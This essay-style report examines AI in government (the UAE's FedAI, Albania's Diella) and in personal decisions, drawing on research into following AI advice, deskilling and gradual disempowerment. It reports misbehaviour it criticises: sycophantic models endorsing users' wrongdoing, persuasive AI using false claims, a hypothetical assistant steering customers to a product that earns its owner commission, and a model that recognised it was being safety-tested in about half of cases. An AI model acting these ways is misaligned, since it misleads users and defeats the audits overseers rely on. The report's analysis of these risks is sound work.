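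On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which departments can build and run agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners that would supply the platform. From March 2027, a personal assistant called Mira should be available to everyone who uses government services. It will deal first with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

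The November strategy describes the goal more cautiously. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, refers to models "supported by" AI agents in half of government operations. An office could meet that target with an agent that only drafts letters. Computer Weekly likewise considered the 50% target achievable if it includes services where AI only assists.

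The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their results by 90%. The second target may mean removing 90% of errors, since an office that gets 95% of its decisions right can't get 90% more of them right. That office's error rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, which is still 50,000 wrong decisions in every 10 million. The announcements give no measured error rates or savings. A minister who is assessed on speed also has a reason not to search thoroughly for errors.

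### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described Diella's main task as assessing each bid for a public contract independently, and quoted Rama's promise of tenders "100% free of corruption". But Rama also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

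ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that Diella's work on tenders was still in development a year after the appointment. Diella began as a chatbot that helps people use the government's online services, and its published record comes from that job. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents in total. These figures come from the government and don't measure corruption in tenders.

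Reports differ on when AI will enter procurement. The government's Media and Information Agency, in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026), reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to introduce it by the autumn of next year, while the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, in *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026), reports that it will start this autumn. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on tenders alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his assurance that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, which matters more to a company that has lost a contract than having an AI in the cabinet.

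Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development, and no one had been convicted when 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* (2026) summarised the case.

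Whatever the courts decide, the case shows a limit of using AI to prevent corruption. An AI has no relatives to favour and doesn't take bribes. But if an official writes the requirements for a road contract so that only one company can meet them, even an honest evaluator will choose that company. A superintelligence might notice the trick, if its instructions allow it to question the requirements. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. A year later, ABC Color reported that still no named person was legally responsible for it.

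### Decisions that nobody can follow

Even an AI that made consistently good decisions might lack the right to make them. The philosopher John Danaher makes this case in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. His argument has two premises:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it.
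2. The more a government relies on algorithms too complex for people to follow, the less they can do either.

Such a government therefore loses legitimacy, even if its results improve. Publishing the data and the code wouldn't solve the problem, because people still couldn't understand how the system reached its decisions. Danaher considers several remedies, including technology that would help people understand the algorithms, but doubts they would be enough.

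One reply is that results and access matter more. Few people can explain how their country approves medicines, and most accept the system because the medicines work. A refugee who can't read the language on a 30-page form has little part in the present system, even if a lawyer could explain it well. If she could describe her situation aloud in her own language and get the right money the next day, she would gain more than she lost. Mira's designers promise something close to this.

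The reply is strongest for routine claims. If the letter states the cleaner's income and the rule behind the refusal, she can check them against her payslips without knowing how the AI works. But someone also has to know that the results are good. Robodebt succeeded for years by the measure its designers cared about, which was the money recovered. People who give up on understanding each decision therefore need independent audits and an appeal that works.

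Danaher's argument is more convincing when the decision is about policy. If a superintelligence raises the pension age to 70 after weighing millions of consequences, a bricklayer with a bad back can't check its reasoning, and he may reject the value it placed on his last working years. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) found some sign that the public makes a similar distinction. In their German survey about EU decisions, people rated the process and results about as highly when politicians took advice from AI as when politicians decided alone, but they considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

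### Could a superintelligence plan an economy?

A government that trusted AI with pensions might also let it decide what the country produces. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no planner could do this rationally. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from 1,000 tonnes of steel, or from 6,000 tonnes of concrete and 20,000 more hours of work. The planner needs a common unit to compare these options. Market prices provide one, because the price of steel reflects what other buyers would do with it. Mises argued that steel has no such price if the state owns all of it and never sells it.

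Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that a planning board could set the prices itself:

1. The board announces a price for steel and for every other material.
2. Factory managers choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices, and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.
3. If steel runs short, the board raises its price. If steel piles up, the board lowers it.
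4. The board repeats this until supply matches demand.

Lange pointed out that markets also find prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he added that a computer could now solve the equations for prices directly, and faster than a market.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main difficulty for a planner is that the facts it needs never exist in one place. A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Hayek used tin to show how prices help with this. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it without having to know why.

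### What more computing power answers

Working out a consistent plan is much easier than it was in Hayek's time. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, each unit of electricity uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel, and households want 95 units of electricity. If e is total electricity and s is total steel, then

e = 95 + 0.5s and s = 0.1e

so the country needs 100 units of electricity and 10 tonnes of steel. With n products there are n equations, and the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ steps. For 10 million products, a computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 minutes. W. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who defended computer planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), noted that there are shortcuts too, since most products use only a few of the others.

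A consistent plan can still be a bad one, and to find the best plan the computer has to compare different ways of making things. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Optimizes You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates that this work grows with about the 3.5th power of the number of products, so the same computer would need about five weeks. If the plan also has to treat each product as a separate one in each of 1,000 towns, such as bread in one town and bread in another, the time rises to about three billion years.

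This objection is weaker than it looks, because the planner doesn't need the best plan. Markets don't find the best plan either, and approximate methods could get close to it, as they do when grid operators schedule power stations. Sensors and sales records also capture a lot of what Hayek's foreman knew. A superintelligence with that information could probably plan much better than any ministry has. It might even do better than markets at some things, such as preparing for a shortage that no company has noticed yet.

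### What would remain

Some of the information a planner needs doesn't exist until people choose. A man who is asked how much extra rent he would pay to live ten minutes nearer his work may give a number that he abandons when he sees the two flats. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering such things. A superintelligence might predict the man's choice better than he could, and it could test its predictions by offering people real flats at different rents. But then it would be running something like a market to get the information it needed for the plan.

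People also have reasons to lie to a planner. A factory manager who could make 1,000 tractors says she can make at most 800, receives a target of 800, and earns a bonus for making 850. Sensors on the machines would show her real capacity, but they can't measure how much somebody values a thing, which the planner also needs to know.

Suppose an owner would sell her flat for any price above €200,000 and a buyer would pay up to €240,000. Each can get a better price by lying about their limit. A planner could prevent this by charging the buyer the figure the seller gives and paying the seller the figure the buyer gives, since neither could then change their own price by lying. But the planner would collect €200,000 and pay out €240,000, and it would lose money in this way whenever the buyer valued the flat more than the seller did. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when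 the two sides' possible values overlap and each side knows only its own, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale without a subsidy or compulsion.

The theorem applies to markets too, where good bargains fail because both sides hold out for more. A superintelligence could avoid this problem only by learning how much people value things without asking them, for instance from everything they read and buy. People who knew this would have a reason to disguise their habits. Even if they didn't disguise them, many would think an efficient housing market didn't justify the surveillance.

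Perfect information would still leave disagreements about what the economy is for. Suppose three citizens rank a hospital, a railway and a tax cut:

| Citizen | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | Railway | Tax cut |
| Ben | Railway | Tax cut | Hospital |
| Carla | Tax cut | Hospital | Railway |

Suppose an AI planner must choose between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut on behalf of three people. Two of them prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the tax cut, and two prefer the tax cut to the hospital, so whatever the planner picks, a majority would rather have something else.

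In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is more than a defect of majority voting. When there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order of preference, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everybody prefers the hospital to the railway, so does the combined ranking.
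- Its order of the hospital and the railway depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of the tax cut.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Intelligence can't get round this limit, because it is a matter of logic. But the theorem covers only methods that use rankings. If Ana will die without the hospital and the others would merely like a little more money, a planner that considers how strong their preferences are can choose the hospital. A superintelligence might estimate those strengths very well. Somebody would still have to decide how many small tax cuts are worth one life, because measurement can't settle that question.

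The same theorem applies to democracies, which deal with it by agreeing on a procedure, such as an election, and letting the losers try again a few years later. A superintelligence could make that procedure work better by telling voters what each option would cost and whom it would help. If the superintelligence made the choice itself, Ben and Carla would need some other way to reopen the question.

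## Everyday decisions left to AI

AI could take charge of private life without any government deciding that it should. Someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy, or how to answer a text message, hands over a small part of the decision and can hand over more the next time.

### From answering to acting

Suppose a man's knee hurts when he runs. An assistant could help in several parts of his life:

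| Area | Answering | Recommending | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Lists common causes of knee pain | Suggests physiotherapy, given his symptoms | Books the appointment and sends his records |
| Shopping | Explains how running shoes differ | Picks a pair for his feet and budget | Orders them |
| Money | Explains how his insurance works | Advises him to pay for the treatment himself | Moves money from his savings |
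| Work | Explains the rules on sick leave | Suggests working from home for a week | Emails his manager and moves his meetings |
| Relationships | Explains how to cancel politely | Drafts a message to his running partner | Sends it in his name |

The assistant can answer his question without knowing anything about him, but to recommend what he should do, it needs facts such as his medical history and bank balance, and some idea of what he cares about. The best advice changes if he would rather run a race next month than protect his knee for the next ten years.

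To act, the assistant also needs permission to spend his money and write in his name. He has to set limits beforehand, such as requiring it to ask before spending more than £100. If the shoes don't fit, he can return them, but he can't take back a tactless message once his friend has read it. An assistant with access to all of this also has more information about him than his doctor, bank or manager, which improves its advice and makes him easier to manipulate.

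Over a billion people use language models every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026). In a 2026 survey by the bank TD, more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

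Nearly a third of American teenagers report having "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, but only 12% turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to a Pew survey cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

The best figures on AI that acts come from programming. Anthropic measured how long its programming tool, Claude Code, works before handing control back to the user. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but it is harder to check an AI's work on personal matters, such as a message ending a friendship.

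### How readily people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Even when the advice had serious consequences, more than 60% followed it.

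In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice from the conversation. Part of the higher figure may come from people who would report following almost any advice, or who were already about to do what the AI advised. But people followed surprising advice more often, which suggests that the AI wasn't just repeating their own plans to them.

The advice didn't make people happier in the long run than a chat about hobbies did. It also did little obvious harm, as only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and the researchers' filter blocked those. When the model had personal information about people, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly better.

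People's attachment to an AI may depend more on familiarity than on what it knows about them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with an AI about relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than the version did. A rule against storing personal data might therefore do little to stop people from becoming attached.

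AI that acts like a companion seems to offer a short-lived benefit. In a month-long experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), it improved people's mood slightly compared with AI that avoided acting like a companion, but the benefit shrank with use, and their emotional and social health didn't improve. Tools with a narrower purpose have done somewhat better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that a well-being app made students very slightly less lonely, and MIT IDE describes a financial adviser that had a lasting effect in correcting people's mistaken beliefs about money.

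### Advice that flatters

Many models tend to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering AI were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, flattery had about the same effect whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a person, so labelling AI advice probably wouldn't help much.

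The experiment didn't compare AI with friends, who also flatter people. But a friend may know the other person in the argument, or get tired of hearing about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't comment directly on the study but pointed to their recent work on reducing flattery.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, distorts their judgments of what matters, or leads them to act against their own values.

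The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking the AI whether to send a message now counts as mild, while leaving decisions to it in many parts of life counts as severe. Claude also checked for signs of actual harm, such as users who sent a romantic message written by the AI and then regretted it because "it wasn't me".

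The last column of the table shows what the same rates would mean for a billion users who each had one conversation a week.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Weekly number among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 760,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 480,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 180,000 |

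The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for programming, which made up around 40% of use.

The rates are rough. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so they could still often disagree about what counts as severe. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and other assistants may have different rates. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't tell the AI.

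In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted a false belief.

People can't rate an assistant lower for a mistake they haven't noticed, so a company that trained its AI only to earn good ratings would risk rewarding it for misleading people. Anthropic also uses other signals in training. When Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering ones.

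### AI against expert persuaders

The AI in those conversations mostly went along with what users wanted. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied AI that tries to change people's minds. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI.

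| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

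AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

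In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. The canvassers had to type, which probably suited them less than talking in person.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect. An assistant used every day has many more chances to persuade, but this experiment can't show whether the effects would add up.

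### Whether people come to think alike

Millions of people who consult the same few models might grow more alike even if nobody tries to persuade them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made stories better individually but more similar to each other.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy AI users. Participants chose how much to use AI, and those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more, so this doesn't show that AI made people neutral.

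A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had models from three companies revise 86 student essays written before ChatGPT existed. Every model moved the essays in the same general direction, and the essays' meaning changed even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit, the conclusion was that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently.

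People who write alike may still think differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared entries to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code had become more similar, but he found no evidence that programmers' approaches had. Contests may be a special case, because a programmer who copies a mediocre approach loses, while a person with a bland opinion about money faces no such penalty.

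*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how a shared AI could make writers converge. In a simple version, each use moves a writer's style a fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's. The gap between two writers then shrinks to (1 − *a*) of its previous size each time. If *a* is 5%, the gap halves after about 14 uses and eventually disappears. But if each writer also drifts a fraction *b* of the way back towards their natural style, the share of the original gap that survives is

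b / (a + b)

When the two pulls are equally strong, half the difference between the writers lasts indefinitely. Whether people end up the same therefore depends on how much of their writing and thinking they still do without the AI.

### How a slight tilt could decide an election

Suppose 30 million people vote in an election, and without AI one candidate would win by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 300,000 votes. Twelve million voters ask the same assistant about the candidates. Its answers slightly favour the trailing candidate, and 1.5% of those voters switch to that candidate as a result.

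That is 180,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 360,000 and the candidate who would have lost wins by 60,000. Yet 98.5% of the people who asked would have voted the same way anyway, and hardly anyone would notice a bias that small in their own conversation.

Now suppose the same 12 million people consult 1,000 separate advisers, each with an equally strong bias but in a random direction. Most of the biases cancel out, and the margin typically moves by about 11,000 votes (2 × 180 × √1,000). People have always taken biased advice from friends and newspapers, but a single assistant is more dangerous because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

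The 1.5% is an assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, not votes, and many voters have firm loyalties. The effects of competing assistants might also cancel out, though the three models that edited the student essays all shifted them in the same direction.

Even unbiased advice can disrupt a market when many people follow it at once, just as it can jam a clear road. If assistants tell ten million savers to sell the same fund on the same morning, the price collapses before most of them can sell.

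### Whether following better advice costs people their freedom

If the advice is good, it may seem that people who follow it lose nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free to the extent that she can live by her own goals.
2. An adviser who knows more than she does can show her how to reach them better than she could alone.
3. She can ignore the advice whenever she likes.
4. Following it therefore makes her more free.

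In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a similar test, under which an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by working things out for themselves. Sharma and colleagues also accept part of the argument. They agree that someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but they don't count that as disempowerment.

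The argument works well for running shoes and insurance, but less well when people need to act for their own reasons. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. If the man with the sore knee has hurt his friend's feelings, an assistant could write a better apology than he could, but the friend wants to know that he is sorry. Raz himself thought that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

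People have long asked friends what to say in a difficult letter, so taking advice about personal matters isn't wrong in itself. Much depends on whether they get reasons to consider or only a verdict to follow. An assistant that explains why a letter may hurt a friend leaves the writer to decide what he owes that friend.

An assistant could also overrule him for his own good, for instance by refusing to order cigarettes. That is paternalism, and it contradicts the third step, because he can no longer ignore the advice. But if he had asked the assistant on Sunday to refuse him cigarettes all week, it would be enforcing his own decision.

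The second step assumes that people's goals stay the same while they take the advice. Suppose a woman loves difficult novels, and her assistant keeps recommending thrillers. A year later she prefers thrillers and likes every suggestion. The assistant has satisfied her preferences partly by changing them. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers have had the same worry about older recommendation systems.

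Good teachers also change what people want, and their students are often grateful, so a change of taste isn't necessarily a loss. But the woman's satisfaction isn't evidence that the change was good for her, because she would be just as satisfied if the assistant had steered her towards whatever was easiest to supply. It would help to ask whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand, though people might have refused some of the education they later valued.

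The second step also assumes that the adviser works for the person it advises. Suppose two insurance policies are almost equally good, and the company that runs the assistant earns £20 when a customer buys the one that costs £2 more. If the assistant recommends that policy, each customer loses too little to complain, while the company makes £20 million from a million sales. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could similarly influence politics by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

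Conflicts of interest are easier to deal with than changing preferences. Doctors and lawyers have conflicts of interest too, and the law requires them to put the patient or client first. Governments could place the same duty on assistants or ban commissions, and customers could pay for advice directly. These measures would help less if the assistant's owner wanted influence instead of money.

### When nobody can check the advice

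A person can check advice by judging the reasons for it, getting a second opinion, or waiting to see how it turns out. All three become harder when the adviser is far more capable than anyone it advises.

A superintelligence could probably give a convincing explanation for bad advice as easily as for good, and people in the persuasion experiments already had trouble recognising false claims. A second AI might share the first one's mistakes, as the comparison of more than 350 models suggested. Results are a good check on choices people make often, such as where to buy groceries. They help much less with choosing a career or a husband, because nobody sees how the alternative would have gone.

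The freedom to ignore the advice would also be worth less. Suppose a woman has to choose between two options. She picks the better one 80% of the time, her adviser does so 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right

(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 96%

of the time. Overruling it would be a mistake in about 24 cases out of 25, so a sensible person would soon stop. Her right to refuse would still exist, but she would have no good reason to use it. That would be fine if the adviser's errors were random. But an adviser could be right 99% of the time and still mislead her in the few decisions that matter most to its owner.

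If AI spends years near human ability, doctors and accountants who have kept their own skills can check its advice. If that stage is brief, people might carry the habits they formed with a weak assistant over to one whose advice nobody can check. A study by Luettgau and colleagues gives some reason to worry, because participants were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice on trivial matters.

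Outsiders could still detect some biases without knowing the right answer to any question. An auditor could send an assistant 10,000 questions about insurance, tell it in a random half of them that its owner earns a commission on one policy, and check whether it recommends that policy more often in that half. With that many questions, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two percentage points. But the test would fail if the AI realised it was being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did in about half of its safety tests.

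## Whether people could take control back

Someone who stops trusting an AI assistant can stop using it, but a hospital or an electricity company can switch off its AI only if it still has enough staff, skills and equipment to do the work without it. If it doesn't, switching off a faulty AI may do more harm than leaving it on.

### How dependence grows

Suppose an electricity company lets AI plan its repairs. Dependence could grow like this:

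1. The AI plans repairs better than the staff did, so the company gives it nearly all the planning.
2. The human planners get less practice, and the company hires fewer new ones.
3. Going back to human planning would now cause delays and mistakes, so the company keeps using the AI even when its plans look odd.
4. The company also lets the AI order parts and schedule crews, because people doing those jobs would slow it down.

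Each step toward losing a skill can be a sensible decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss can begin before AI is able to do the job. A student who expects AI to be planning repairs five years from now has little reason to learn how.

Now suppose the company has 200 operators who could run its network without AI, and it needs 120 of them to cover every shift. If 7% leave each year and the company replaces none of them, the number left after t years is

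200 × 0.93^t

The company has just enough after seven years, 97 after ten (about half the original number), and 23 after thirty. It becomes unable to run without AI even though nobody decided that it should.

Rebuilding also gets slower the longer the company waits. If each operator can train one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, 97 operators could get the total back above 120 in two years. With only 23 operators left, it would take six years, even if nobody else left.

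### Why watching a machine is poor practice

Trained operators could also do less than their number implies, because people lose skills they don't use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in automated factories and aircraft. A practised operator can move a chemical process to a new setting with few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or they made a mistake. Yet people usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

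An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time for this. Supervising the machine doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

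Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. A company that tests its staff soon after it introduces AI could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer holds twenty years later.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before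 the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

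AI may not have been the cause, because the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, though their habits might change.

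Another result from the study supports his caution. On days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. The AI may have made up for only about half of a real loss of skill, something else may have lowered the rate on all days, or the difference may be due to chance.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

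| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group.

Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its markers, a habit that could fade once the AI is gone for good. If so, a hospital that gave up AI permanently might soon recover, but its doctors would perform worst during a sudden one-day outage.

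Neither study covers long-term dependence. The experienced Norwegian doctors did only about 180 examinations each with AI, and even the less experienced ones had learned the job without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Bainbridge's concern about people who have never done the job unaided is plausible but largely untested in medicine.

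### What it costs to keep the skills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them realistic simulators if that was too risky. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general ways of diagnosing problems. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

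Hospitals could do something similar. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They don't think hospitals need to preserve every old skill. Doctors who let AI spot polyps may use the time to examine the bowel more thoroughly. The skills to protect are those people would need if the AI failed or misled them.

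An organisation also has to maintain equipment that works without the AI and replace people who leave. In the 2000s the US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The Navy could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. Restoring a skill is much harder if every organisation has dropped it.

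Having doctors practice without AI is meant to protect patients, but it can also harm them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a hospital did 500 of its 10,000 colonoscopies without AI, its doctors would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients. The real number may be lower, since AI has often helped less in routine care than in trials.

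For the electricity company, the main cost is wages. If each operator costs $100,000 a year, keeping 200 costs $20 million a year, even though the AI does their normal work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a long AI failure, which would cost the region $5 billion if nobody could take over. Without the operators, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so they are worth keeping. But a company that dismissed them would have a 90% chance of going ten years without such a failure and saving $200 million, and its customers would bear most of the loss if one happened. Regulators would therefore probably have to require fallback capacity and test it by having companies switch their AI off.

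### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they live under, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on their work, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

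Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Because people earn money to spend on coffee, companies sell coffee that people like. If AI does the same work for less, wages fall and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that keeps paying people to do or closely supervise the work may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

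For example, suppose output grows tenfold while workers' share falls from 60% to 3%. For every $60 they earned before, they would earn $30. A 10% tax on the rest of output would raise another $97. If the government shared that among the workers, they would have $127, more than twice their old income, but three quarters of it would depend on whoever sets the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, because people grow richer while losing their say in how the economy is run. They also describe a worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

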